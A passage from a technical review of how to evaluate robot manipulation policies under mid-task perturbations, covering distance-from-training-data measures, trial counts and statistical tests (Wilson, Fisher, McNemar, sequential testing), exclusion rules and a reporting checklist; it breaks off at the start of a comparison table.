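Scaling by the spacing creates a different problem when there are few demonstrations. If 12 demonstrations are scattered at random over the square, neighbours are about 2.9 cm apart on average, and with 200 they are about 0.7 cm apart. A block 3 cm from the nearest demonstration gets a score of about 1 with the small dataset and 4 with the large one, so the same gap looks ordinary in the sparser data. Yet the policy trained on fewer demonstrations is likely to be worse. For example, Cowling's ACT policies, which had no large-scale pretraining, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. Reporting the unscaled distance and the spacing alongside the score prevents this misreading.

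The spacing between visited states has to be measured across different demonstrations, because successive images in one recording are nearly identical. At 20 cm per second and 30 images per second, the gripper moves only 0.7 cm between images, so including these pairs would make almost any new state look extremely unusual. A single distance that covers both position and angle also needs a rule for how many degrees count as a centimetre.

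The last option is to measure distance in a learned feature space, the lists of numbers into which a policy's network converts its observations. *FreeSpeed* (2026) uses this to track how far a robot drifts from the human demonstrations when a program changes its speed. The calculation takes the features that the policy's encoder passes to the part that generates actions, finds the five closest feature lists in the training data, and averages the distances to them:

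d(x) = (‖φ(x) − φ(x₁)‖ + … + ‖φ(x) − φ(x₅)‖) / 5,

where φ(x) is the feature list for the current observation and x₁ to x₅ are the five closest training observations. This gives one value each time the policy plans new actions. It works for changes that have no natural unit, such as fog or a new tablecloth. It can also register a sudden jump if the features cover several images in a row, as they do for one *FreeSpeed* policy that uses eight.

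A feature distance can understate or overstate how much a perturbation affects a policy. If the network's features barely depend on the block's position, moving the block produces a small distance even though the arm reaches for the wrong place. A change in lighting may alter the features a lot without affecting the actions. Each policy also has its own features, so distances can't be compared directly between policies.

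All four measures can be put on a common scale. The team can leave out one whole demonstration at a time, measure how far its states are from the remaining demonstrations, and report the percentage of those distances that the perturbed state's distance exceeds. A result such as "further from the data than 99% of left-out demonstration states" means the same thing in any units. But the scale stops at 100%, so it can't distinguish a block 5 cm outside the data from one 20 cm outside.

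### Evidence that distance predicts success

The most detailed numbers come from a simulated test of where a policy can safely take over. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, study robots on which a language-model agent plans the task and hands control to a learned policy for the physical work. They define the policy's handoff boundary as the set of observations from which it completes a command with at least a chosen probability:

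B = {o : P(o) ≥ 1 − ε}.

With ε = 0.2, for example, B contains every observation o from which the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time.

They can't measure this probability for every observation, so they use distance to estimate it. They trained π0.5 further on short recordings of contact with an object, such as picking up a stapler, that started from many gripper positions. Then they tested it on 147 such subtasks from new starting poses and measured the distance from the gripper to the nearest training trajectory, with positions taken relative to the object.

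Success from the new poses was 83.7% overall, at least 82.2% at every distance up to 40 mm, and 59.1% beyond 60 mm. In the invented example above, a 6 cm shift left the gripper 4 cm from the nearest practised position and a 10 cm shift left it 8 cm away. These distances would fall on either side of the drop. The comparison is only suggestive, because the trials began from a fixed pose, whereas a mid-task perturbation also leaves the arm moving and possibly executing old actions. The distance measurement also omitted the gripper's angle.

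Fang and colleagues also analysed Harness VLA, a system whose agent calls a policy trained on whole tasks. When the agent corrected the arm and called the policy again, the gripper was on average 80.1 mm from the training trajectories, and 36.8% of those episodes succeeded. When it called the policy from the initial pose, 71.5% succeeded. Distance may explain only part of this gap, since the agent normally called the policy again after something had gone wrong.

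They then gave the same agent rules for using the policy, including one to place the gripper 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point before grasping. Overall success rose from 72.0% to 86.0% with the same whole-task policy. This is better evidence that the starting position matters, although the rules also required shorter commands and a check of the result after each call.

Cowling tested ten standard ball placements on a real arm and compared each placement's success rate with its distance from the nearest training placement. The rank correlation was −0.63, so success rates tended to fall with distance. With only ten placements, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.053).

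The relation was −0.53 for policies trained on 12 demonstrations and +0.15 for those trained on 200. A likely reason is that with 200 demonstrations almost every placement is close to one of them, so the remaining differences in distance are too small to matter. One placement lay outside the area covered by the demonstrations but only 6 mm from a training point, so checking only whether the ball was inside or outside that area would have classed it as new.

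Some failures are unrelated to the ball's position. In 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts, the arm never left its rest pose. Cowling also tried to predict success from how accurately each policy reproduced the actions in held-out demonstrations. Diffusion Policy, trained on recordings that included the idle moments before the demonstrator moved, had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Accuracy on demonstrated states therefore can't replace a distance measured in the state the perturbation creates.

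There is less evidence for the other measures. Shin and colleagues use the distance from robot states in successful runs as one of several signals that something has gone wrong. They combine the signals, so the results don't show how well distance works alone. The distance uses only the robot's own joint and gripper readings, so moving a block doesn't affect it until the arm starts behaving differently.

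They also tested image similarity as a way to choose the imagined future image that guides the robot. Choosing the image whose features most resembled the current view worked less reliably than using a selector trained on the outcomes of earlier recoveries. This is a reason not to assume that visually familiar situations are easy, though it doesn't directly test whether feature distance predicts success after a perturbation.

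None of these studies measures the distance from the visited states at the moment of a mid-task perturbation and compares it with the outcome. A team that logs the positions of the gripper and the block could use data it already has to sort its runs by this distance and check whether the success rate falls as the distance grows.

### The same disturbance, less novel to one policy

Dong and colleagues' real-robot test, in which an operator moved the target by hand, shows how much the training data can matter. All versions of the policy π0 learned from 35 human demonstrations plus simulated ones. The target stayed still in the ordinary simulated demonstrations, while the "adversarial" ones contained the sudden jumps described earlier, each followed by a recovery that a motion planner computed.

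| Simulated training data | Gripper reached the grasping position | Success on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 25% |
| Adversarial | 80% | 60% |
| Adversarial, with more realistic images | 80% | 60% |

In 20 trials, success rates of 25% and 60% are 5 and 12 successes. If the operator pushed similarly across versions, the disturbances were about the same size in centimetres but much less novel to the policies with adversarial training. Dong and colleagues attribute those policies' advantage to having practised recoveries.

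Another possible explanation is that the jumps also spread the target over the whole workspace and all angles, while the ordinary data kept it mostly near the centre and favoured half of the possible angles. The operator's push may have moved the object somewhere that was unfamiliar to the first policy even as a starting position. The adversarial data also helped without any disturbance. For policies trained only on simulated demonstrations, first-attempt success on the real robot was 45% with ordinary data and 60% with adversarial data. The gripper reached the grasping position in 45% of trials with ordinary data and 75% with adversarial data.

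Without a disturbance, the two policies with adversarial training succeeded on the first attempt in 65% and 75% of trials. The push lowered those rates by 5 and 15 percentage points. Dong and colleagues don't report an undisturbed score for the policy trained on the 35 human demonstrations plus ordinary simulated data, so its 25% success rate when pushed may reflect a weaker policy as well as a larger drop from the push.

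A third training set could separate the explanations. It would contain the same wide range of positions and angles, but the target would never move after the start. If a policy trained on this set did almost as well under the operator's push, position coverage would be the main cause. If it did about as badly as the first policy, the recoveries would matter more.

Training on recovery demonstrations doesn't always help much. Those in *LIBERO-RECOVER* are concentrated around grasping and placing, where ordinary demonstrations offer less practice, and they helped GR00T N1.5 only slightly. When OpenVLA-OFT started from failure states, they raised its success rate only from 20.8% to 25.4%, while its success rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%.

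A report should therefore compare the test disturbance with those in the training data by kind, size and onset, because the presence of "recovery data" alone does not make a disturbance familiar. Without those details for the operator's pushes, readers cannot tell whether Dong and colleagues' real test stayed within the range covered in training.

### When the training data are undisclosed

Developers often release a model without all of its training data. A team that fine-tunes such a model (trains it further) on its own demonstrations can at least use those demonstrations as the reference. The team knows every starting position and visited state in them, so it can calculate all four distances. These distances work best for comparing perturbations of one policy, or policies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

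Distance from the fine-tuning set is a limited measure because earlier training may cover situations that the set lacks. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned π0, which has large-scale pretraining, and trained ACT on the same simulated data. With their most realistic version of the data, π0 succeeded on the first attempt in 60% of real trials and ACT in 20%. Each test scene was equally far from the simulated demonstrations for both policies, so distance alone could not have predicted the gap. The policies also differ in design, so pretraining isn't necessarily the whole reason for it.

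Sometimes part of the earlier data is public. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares π0 and π0.5, whose training data include DROID, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. When the instructions used phrasings that are common in DROID, π0's success rate was within 1% of π0.5's. With other phrasings, the gap was 14%. Even a partial reference can therefore reveal which conditions favour one model. But a phrasing that is rare in DROID may be common in the data that aren't public, so the reference can make an instruction look newer to the model than it is.

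Another option is to find a substitute for the missing data. Fang and colleagues had no documentation of the training data for LingBot-VLA, the policy that Harness VLA uses, so they measured its distances from public demonstrations that match the model's released normalization statistics. These statistics are summary numbers, such as averages, that a policy uses to rescale its inputs and outputs. The match makes it plausible that the policy was trained on these demonstrations, but different sets of demonstrations can share the same statistics. The 80.1 mm figure for that policy depends on this substitution.

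If there is no usable reference, a team can compare the run in which the change is present from the start (Pre) with the undisturbed run. This comparison doesn't require access to the training data. A small drop in performance suggests that the policy can handle the arrangement, whether because it was trained on something similar or because it generalises well.

This substitute has several limits:

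- It mixes novelty with difficulty. A block next to a wall may be harder to grasp for every policy, including one that practised it there.
- It misses the new combination of gripper and block, because the arm hasn't yet approached the old place. Only the mid-task run includes it, together with the progress that the arm made before the change and the shorter time left after it.
- The undisturbed run may itself be unfamiliar. The ten policies that Pakdamansavoji tested had learned in three simulated scenes and worked in a fourth that was new to them.
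- It gives a rate for a group of runs and no distance for a single run, so it can't show which of 50 shifts was the most unusual.

In Pakdamansavoji's results, the new combination added little on average. Physical changes made mid-task reduced performance by 0.6 percentage points more than the same changes present from the start of the instruction, with an uncertainty range from 2.2 points more to 0.9 points less. These changes included disturbances to the robot as well as moved objects. The average could also combine cases where the arm's earlier progress helped with cases where its position hurt.

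A drop in success also can't be both the measure of a perturbation's size and the result of the test. If a team called two shifts equally large because each lowered a policy's success rate by 20 points when present from the start of the run, it could not then use those 20 points as evidence of the policy's robustness.

The fine-tuning distance and the changed-from-start run are more informative together. If the block lands 10 cm outside the fine-tuning data and the policy's score barely drops, the earlier training probably covers that position, or the policy generalises to it. If the block lands 1 cm from a demonstration and the score still drops 30 points, the distance probably leaves out something important, such as the block's angle or a wall that obstructs the gripper.

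## Trial counts, excluded trials and statistical tests

In Dong and colleagues' test with a hand-moved target, the policy trained on ordinary simulated demonstrations succeeded on the first attempt in 5 of 20 runs, and a policy trained on sudden jumps did so in 12 of 20. Physical tests commonly use 20 runs per policy because a person has to reset the scene and watch every run. With so few runs, even a gap of 35 percentage points leaves some doubt about which policy is better.

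### What 5 successes against 12 can show

A success rate from 20 runs is only an estimate of the policy's true rate. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For 5 successes in 20 runs the interval is 11% to 47%, and for 12 in 20 it is 39% to 78%.

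The two intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether the policies differ. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. If the policies were equally good, 17 successes in 40 runs would split at least as unevenly as 5 against 12, in either direction, 5.4% of the time (p = 0.054), just above the conventional limit of 5%. One more success for the policy with 12 would have lowered p to 0.025, and an operator could make that difference by waiting longer for a slow recovery.

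The number of runs a team needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it wants to detect. If the true success rates are 25% and 60%, about 30 runs per policy give an 80% chance of a significant result, by the usual approximate formula. If they are 50% and 60%, the team needs about 390 per policy. In real-robot tests, Shin and colleagues recorded 50 successes in 90 trials without real-world tuning and 55 with it. Those scores are hard to tell apart, as Fisher's test gives a p of around 0.5.

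Simulation makes such numbers of trials practical. Zhang and colleagues use 8,000 cases and offer a subset of 800, called Lite, for quick checks. Across 14 policies, success rates and losses on Lite were within 2.4 points of those on the full set. The largest difference was in the loss of the VLA MolmoAct2, which was 11.0 points on Lite and 13.4 on the full set. Lite also preserved 88 of the 91 pairwise rankings, and the policies in the three pairs that changed order were at most 2.3 points apart on the full set.

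**Sessions and people.** The calculations for 5 and 12 successes treat the 20 runs of each policy as independent, all with the same chance of success. Suppose instead that each policy gets two sessions of 10 runs, on different days and with different people pushing the block. The true success rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 16 points around an average of 50%. That is a little less variation than between Ana and Ben, whose 69% and 31% lie 19 points either side of 50%. The correlation between two runs in the same session is then

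ρ = 0.16² / (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.1,

and 20 runs in sessions of 10 contain as much information as

20 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 10.5

independent runs. With 10.5 runs, the Wilson intervals widen to 8–55% and 32–83%. Fisher's test on the nearest whole numbers, 3 successes in 10 and 6 in 10, gives p = 0.37.

Differences between sessions need the same remedy as differences between people. The team runs every policy in every session, in random order, and compares the policies within each session.

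The number of people limits how far the result extends to other testers. If five people each test both policies and all five find the same one better, chance alone would produce such agreement 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). With six people, it would do so 3% of the time. More runs by the same five people make each person's comparison more reliable, but five is still a small sample.

### Comparing paired runs

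Each run in a mid-task test can often be paired with an undisturbed run from the same starting state. Zhang and colleagues ran each policy on 8,000 such pairs. For MolmoAct2, the pairs fall into four groups.

| | Succeeds after the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds undisturbed** | 5,091 (preserved) | 1,336 (lost) |
| **Fails undisturbed** | 264 (gained) | 1,309 |

MolmoAct2 succeeded in 5,091 + 1,336 = 6,427 undisturbed runs (80.3%) and in 5,091 + 264 = 5,355 runs with a change (66.9%). The preserved successes cancel out of the difference, so the net change is

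(264 − 1,336) / 8,000 = −13.4 percentage points.

The share of earlier successes that the policy lost is

1,336 / 6,427 = 20.8%.

McNemar's test uses only the 1,600 pairs with different outcomes. If the perturbation had no net effect, each of these pairs would be like a fair coin toss, equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The number of losses would then average 800, with a standard deviation of 20. The 1,336 losses are nearly 27 standard deviations above that average, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

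Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of MolmoAct2's 13.4-point loss is about 0.48 points if the analysis keeps the pairs together and 0.69 if it treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. An unpaired comparison would need about twice as many runs to be equally precise.

A perturbation can change individual outcomes even when the McNemar result isn't significant, because gains and losses can cancel out. Of 1,000 cases, the world-action model HiMem-WAM solved 66 only without a mid-task camera shift and 67 only with it. The outcome differed in 133 cases, with almost no net change. Null controls would show how many outcomes change when the camera stays where it is.

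Dong and colleagues tested every policy on the same 20 starting scenes, so the results of the two policies that succeeded 5 and 12 times can be paired by scene. The totals alone do not determine the result of the paired comparison. The table shows three ways the same totals could arise.

| Scenes both policies solve | Only the first policy | Only the second policy | Neither | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
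| 5 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0.065 |
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 0.14 |

The evidence that the second policy is better is strongest when it succeeds in every scene where the first does, plus seven more. It is weakest when the two policies have no successful scene in common, which suggests that luck decided many of the runs. If the operator pushes differently each time, the two runs of a pair share a starting scene but not a perturbation, so each policy is more likely to succeed in some scenes where the other fails.

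### Why a weak policy can have the smallest drop

The next table adds two policies from the same benchmark, the world-action model DiT4DiT and the VLA SmolVLA.

| Policy | Undisturbed success | Lost | Gained | Net loss | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 1,336 | 264 | 13.4 points | 20.8% |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 2,205 | 147 | 25.7 points | 42.3% |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 1,170 | 287 | 11.0 points | 56.1% |

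SmolVLA has the smallest net loss of all 14 policies but loses the largest share of its successes. It succeeds in only 26.1% of undisturbed runs, so it can't lose more than 26.1 points. In one group of cases, which start with objects in altered positions, it succeeded in only 0.4% of undisturbed runs, so perturbations could lower its score there by at most 0.4 points.

The share of successes lost corrects for this, but it can show a loss even when the perturbation has no effect. Under such a perturbation, a policy that succeeds in half of its runs by luck would, in 20 pairs, succeed in about 10 undisturbed runs and fail in about 5 of the matching disturbed runs, so it would appear to lose 50% of its successes. It would also succeed in about 5 disturbed runs where the matching undisturbed run failed, so the net loss would be about zero.

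Simulators reduce this problem by replaying the same actions and random numbers up to the change. A physical robot can't do this, so the share of successes it loses always includes some failures due to chance. Null-control pairs, in which nobody moves the block, measure how large that part is. If 15% of successes turn into failures in these pairs, a 20% loss after a real shift is weak evidence of harm.

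### When the perturbation never happens

The gripper may never come within 6 cm of the block, or there may be no valid position to move the block to. The team still has to decide how these runs count toward the score.

Suppose a team plans 100 pairs of runs, each with one undisturbed run and one in which the block is to be moved, and the policy succeeds in 70 of the undisturbed runs. In 60 pairs the block moves as planned, and the policy succeeds in 50 of these without the move and 35 with it. In 25 pairs the gripper never reaches the distance that triggers the move, and the policy succeeds in 5 with or without a planned move. In the last 15 pairs the policy succeeds in every undisturbed run but could not succeed after the move, which would put the block out of the robot's reach.

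| Rule | Undisturbed success | Success after the change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 and give the 40 pairs without a valid change their undisturbed outcome | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Drop the impossible moves but keep the pairs that never reach the trigger | 65% | 47% | 18 points |
| Keep only the 60 pairs in which the block moved as planned | 83% | 58% | 25 points |
| Move the block even when this makes the task impossible, and count those runs as failures | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

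The policy behaves identically in all four rows, but the loss doubles from the first to the last. The last rule counts the 15 impossible runs as failures, though a perfect robot would fail them too, so its result depends on the scenes as much as on the policy.

**Keeping the undisturbed outcome.** Pakdamansavoji follows the first rule. In the eight main kinds of change in CALVIN-MAX, the change took place in 45 to 81% of cases, depending on the policy. The other cases count as if nothing had been planned. This keeps every policy on the same list of cases, and nobody can improve a score by discarding awkward ones. It also shrinks the measured loss, because

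loss over all cases = share of cases with a change × loss in those cases.

The last column below is calculated from his counts with this formula. RoboFlamingo is a vision-language model with a memory of earlier images.

| Policy | Cases with a change | Loss over all cases | Loss where the change happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 80.5% | 4.6 points | 5.7 points |
| RoboFlamingo | 55.3% | 4.4 points | 8.0 points |
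| 3D Diffuser Actor | 44.6% | 6.1 points | 13.7 points |

In the cases where the perturbation happened, RoboFlamingo lost 8.0 points and FLOWER lost 5.7, yet RoboFlamingo appears slightly more robust when all cases are counted. A weak policy often fails an earlier instruction in CALVIN's sequence of five, so the perturbation planned for a later instruction never happens and the case counts as no loss.

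The last column isn't a perfectly fair comparison either, because each policy has its own set of cases with a change. FLOWER's set contains more late instructions, which the weaker policies did not reach. A team comparing two policies can use only the cases in which the change happened for both, though that leaves fewer cases.

The dilution also differs between kinds of change, because some changes take place less often than others. Pooled over the ten policies, the change took place in 73.6% of the visual cases and 52.1% of the physical ones, mainly because the script often found no valid place for a moved object or an obstacle. A loss of 10 points among the cases with a change would therefore average 7.4 points over all visual cases and 5.2 over all physical ones. Pakdamansavoji reports both kinds of average for changes to the robot. The loss from a block slipping from the gripper averaged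 1.6 points over all cases and 4.9 over those where the slip happened. A slip was possible in only 11 to 26 of the 49 cases per policy, because the robot has to be holding a block.

Zhang and colleagues replace invalid changes before any policy runs, then score every case, including those that never reach the trigger. They also report coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the change occurred and the share in which the policy later received a new image. Coverage ranged from 87.7% for SmolVLA to 96.6% for MolmoAct2, so whether to count the cases that never reach the trigger matters less than in CALVIN-MAX. Dividing by coverage would raise MolmoAct2's loss from 13.4 to about 13.9 points and SmolVLA's from 11.0 to about 12.6. Each LIBERO-MAX case is a single instruction, so there is no earlier instruction whose failure could stop the policy from reaching the change.

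Shin and colleagues deliberately exclude irreversible situations, such as an object leaving the workspace, severe occlusion or physical damage. In simulation, they run 120 episodes for each of LIBERO's four task groups, split equally among three kinds of disturbance. Every method faces the same disturbances, which makes the comparison fair.

Excluding trials in which the robot could not have recovered suits a study of recovery methods, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to how often a robot would fail in a kitchen where things also roll off the table. The number of excluded trials depends on where a team draws the line between a difficult situation and an impossible one. A team that excludes trials with a half-hidden block as severe occlusion gets an easier test than one that keeps them.

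In a test on a real robot, runs also go wrong because the operator pushes too late or too far. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, and the operator then discards four of the failures as "bad pushes". The success rate rises from 50% to 63% (10 of 16). The operator may be right about all four, but nobody has checked whether some of the ten successes also followed bad pushes.

Excluding runs based only on the measured push prevents this. For example, a run could count if the block moved 5 to 7 cm while the gripper was 4 to 8 cm away. A program can apply these limits to the log without using the outcome, and the team repeats any run that falls outside them. Running out of time, dropping the block and hitting the table result from the policy's behaviour, so they should count as failures.

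Equipment and software crashes need their own rule. Pakdamansavoji reruns cases that fail for technical reasons and never drops them, while Zhang and colleagues count a missing final result as a failure in their 800-case subset. Rerunning is safer for comparing policies, because a server crash is unrelated to the policy unless the policy's own program caused it.

### Cases that share a rollout

Several CALVIN-MAX cases can use the same undisturbed run. The 1,526 cases per policy in Pakdamansavoji's main test come from 385 instruction sequences, or about four per sequence. If the policy fails the first instruction of a sequence, the cases planned for later instructions all count as failures. Treating cases from the same sequence as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

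He therefore resamples whole sequences, a method known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 385 sequences at random from the 385, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the cases from the drawn sequences and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

When he averages over the ten policies, each draw uses the same sequences for all of them, because they share the sequences too.

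The group to resample depends on what the runs have in common. In their camera experiment, Zhang and colleagues resampled the 40 tasks that many cases share, and separately resampled groups of cases with the same starting arrangement. A mid-task camera shift still hurt performance less than one at reset, so that result did not come from a few unusual tasks. In a physical test, the groups are sessions or people. The method needs more than a handful of groups, because with only two sessions, A and B, a draw can give only A twice, B twice or one of each.

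These intervals describe only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, not from differences between trained versions of the same policy, such as the three versions of MoDE.

### Many comparisons and low power

A benchmark with many policies produces many tests, and some will look significant by chance. If ten policies had no true effect and a team tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming independent tests. Comparing all 14 of Zhang and colleagues' policies in pairs takes 91 tests.

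Both benchmarks use Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive across the tests at or below 5%. With ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

For each kind of change, Pakdamansavoji subtracted the success rate with the change in place from the start (Pre) from the rate with a mid-task change (Mid). The main test was whether this timing effect was more favourable for visual changes than for physical ones. Averaged over the ten policies, the difference between visual and physical changes was 6.0 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 7.9. The uncorrected 95% interval excluded zero for seven of the ten policies, but only four remained significant after Holm's correction.

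The other six policies may still have a real difference. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists, and Pakdamansavoji estimated in advance that his design had a power of about 0.25 for a 5-point effect in a single policy. If all ten policies had a 5-point effect, the test would detect it in two or three of them on average. He therefore draws a conclusion about the ten policies as a group and does not rank them.

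Tests with low power also tend to overstate the effects they detect. When power is below 50%, an estimate has to be larger than the true effect to count as significant. If the true effect is 5 points, such a test detects it only when chance pushes the estimate above 5 points. Physical tests with 20 runs per policy have the same problem, so a significant gap in a small test is probably larger than the real one.

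A non-significant result is weak evidence that two conditions are the same. For example, Pakdamansavoji's timing effect for physical changes was near zero, but its interval included a loss of up to 2.2 points. To show that two conditions match, a study needs to set a margin for the difference between them and run enough cases for the whole interval to fit inside it.

### Fixing the hypotheses in advance

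A team that chooses its comparisons after seeing the results can unintentionally pick one that came out large by chance. Pakdamansavoji formed six hypotheses on 672 cases, then fixed them and the analysis program before running 1,526 new cases. The difference between visual and physical timing effects, averaged over the ten policies, fell from 9.3 points on the first set to 6.0 on the second. It was smaller on the new cases for nine of the policies, including FLOWER, where it fell from 8.9 points to 2.7.

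Of the 385 sequences in the second set, 204 also contained a case from the first set, so some of the second set's cases were not entirely new. On the other 181 sequences, the difference was 4.8 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 7.6. The main finding holds there too, but a stricter separation would have used different sequences from the start.

Fixing the margins before seeing the results matters as much as fixing the questions. One hypothesis was that if the script returned the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction after a visual change, the policy would succeed as often as when the change was there from the start. The margin for "as often" was set beforehand at 3 points. Three policies met it, and FLOWER and GR-1 missed it by less than a point. Someone choosing the margin after seeing these results could have picked 4 points and reported that five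 policies met it.

Two of the six hypotheses needed kinds of tests that the new cases did not include, so he labelled those results exploratory. The plan was in a dated internal record, not a public registry, so readers have to trust the date. A small laboratory can do better with very little effort by posting a one-page plan online before the first run. The plan would give the number of runs, the onset, the rule for invalid runs, the main comparison and the statistical test.

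### Stopping a physical test early

Doing 20 more runs per policy and testing again after a result of 5 successes against 12 (p = 0.054) makes a false alarm more likely. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, testing halfway and again at the end raises the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, and testing at five equally spaced points raises it to about 14%.

Sequential tests let a team check the results after every run without this penalty. In one simple version, the team runs two policies in pairs, from the same starting scene and in random order. The team starts with a score of 1 and ignores pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail. It multiplies the score by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does. It concludes that the new policy is better as soon as the score reaches 20.

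If the new policy is no better, each counted pair is at most as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Even at equal odds, a pair multiplies the score by 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 on average, so the expected score never grows. A score that starts at 1 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% however often the team checks the results and whenever it stops.

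| Pairs in which only the old policy succeeds | Pairs in which only the new policy succeeds, to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |

In the most favourable pattern for Dong and colleagues' 20 scenes, the better policy alone succeeded in seven scenes and the other policy alone in none. The score would be 1.5⁷ = 17.1. One more scene where only the better policy succeeded would have been enough, and the team could have kept testing. In the middle pattern, where the better policy alone succeeded in nine scenes and the other alone in two, the score would be 9.6.

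This flexibility means that the sequential test needs eight wins and no losses to reach significance, while an ordinary one-sided test on a number of scenes fixed in advance can reach it with five. Sequential testing saves robot time mainly when one policy is much better, because the team can stop long before the number of runs it would otherwise have planned. The team should still set a maximum number of runs, since testing two nearly equal policies could take weeks without producing a decision.

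## What a report must state for others to repeat the test

Another laboratory can repeat a test only if the report describes it fully, but reports of ordinary robot tests have often left out basic details. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) observed in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that papers commonly gave a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success.

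### Guidance for ordinary robot tests

Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate while lowering the cup, then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of them counted the run as a failure and the third counted it as a success. They therefore recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the test. The person who designed the task should write the definition and somebody else should score the runs, because a second person notices gaps in the wording more easily.

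The starting conditions matter just as much. In a shirt-folding test, two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so an uneven mix of arrangements could have made either policy look much better. After the laboratory was reorganised, the first policy failed all eight runs from arrangements where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. Because the arrangements were the same, the researchers could tell that something else had changed.

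Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend recording which steps of a task a policy completes. One of their policies served a pancake in only 4 of 23 runs but flipped it in all 23. For some measures they use signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements over time, which a program can check automatically. One of their rules is that if the left arm drops a spatula, the right arm should pick it up within 10 seconds. A mid-task test could similarly require the gripper to close on the block within 10 seconds of the move. Every policy would then have the same time to recover, however long it took to reach the onset.

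*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) later added more measures of how well a robot moves. On eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots, it measures the length of the gripper's path, the smoothness of the motion, collisions, slips and the coordination between the arms. In a mid-task test, these measures are most useful if they start at the onset of the perturbation. Suppose two policies each move the gripper 60 cm before the perturbation moves the block, and then 20 cm and 40 cm to recover. The second path is 25% longer over the whole run, but twice as long after the onset. If the perturbation pushes the arm itself, the team should also subtract the movement caused by the push, because the policy didn't cause it.

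Automatic scoring of such details is still difficult. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* called it promising but not yet reliable on physical robots. *BOT-Scale* (2026) compares four automatic scorers on 800 videos. The best one, which was the only one trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.79 on all the videos but 0.59 on the 505 successful runs. Another fell from 0.45 to 0.06. These programs therefore seem better at separating success from failure than at grading successes, so a report that uses an automatic score should also include some human judgements to check it against.

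### A reporting list for mid-task tests

The advice on test conditions in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* and the task variations in *RoboEval* concern the scene before the robot starts. A report on a mid-task perturbation must also describe the conditions when the perturbation begins. The list below is based on that guidance and on problems in published perturbation tests, and is not an established standard. The example entries are invented.

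| Item | Example entry for a moved block | Reason to state it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | A 5 cm wooden block slides sideways without turning | A slide and a turn need different corrections |
| Onset rule | The gripper's centre first comes within 6 cm of the block's surface | A later change leaves less time to respond |
| Intended and achieved magnitude | 6 cm intended; 5.9 cm measured on average, standard deviation 0.2 cm | The block may not move as far as planned |
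| Landing state relative to training data | Block 1.5 cm from the nearest demonstrated start; gripper 4 cm from the nearest practised position relative to it | The same distance can be familiar to one policy and new to another |
| Delivery and perturber | A motorised platform; the operator doesn't know which policy is running | A visible hand is a second disturbance |
| Persistence | The block stays in its new place | Old actions may become correct again if the block returns |
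| Control runs | The same 50 scenes undisturbed, with the block in its new place from the start, and with the platform on but still | The measured loss depends on the comparison |
| Query interval | 10 of 16 predicted actions per image, at 20 actions per second | The policy can't react between images |
| Time limit | 30 seconds from the start of the run | A slow recovery counts only if it fits within the limit |
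| Success rule | The block stays 5 cm above the table for 2 seconds | Observers can disagree about untidy endings |
| Exclusions | Runs with a shift outside 5 to 7 cm repeated; 3 of 53 | Discarding failures raises the score |
| Number of trials | 50 per policy and condition, over five sessions | A few runs can't separate similar policies |
| Seeds | Three trained copies, with the random seeds for training and testing | Another copy of the same policy can score differently |
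| Software versions | Exact versions of the policy's weights, control program and camera driver | An update can change the robot's behaviour |
| Video | Every run, from the policy's cameras and one outside view | Readers can check the timing and the verdicts |

Readers can work out the delivery, the persistence and roughly the onset from a good video even if the text omits them, but they can't see how many old actions were waiting in the queue or which version of the policy was running. The team has to log these last two during the test, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

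### What recent physical tests state

The detail varies widely across three papers from 2026. Dong and colleagues moved the target by hand, and Lee and colleagues disrupted what the robot saw. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the policy π0.5 that adds a recovery instruction to the original one when it detects trouble, and the unchanged policy carries on. In the paper's physical test, the target object moved after the robot had started.

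| Item | Dong and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
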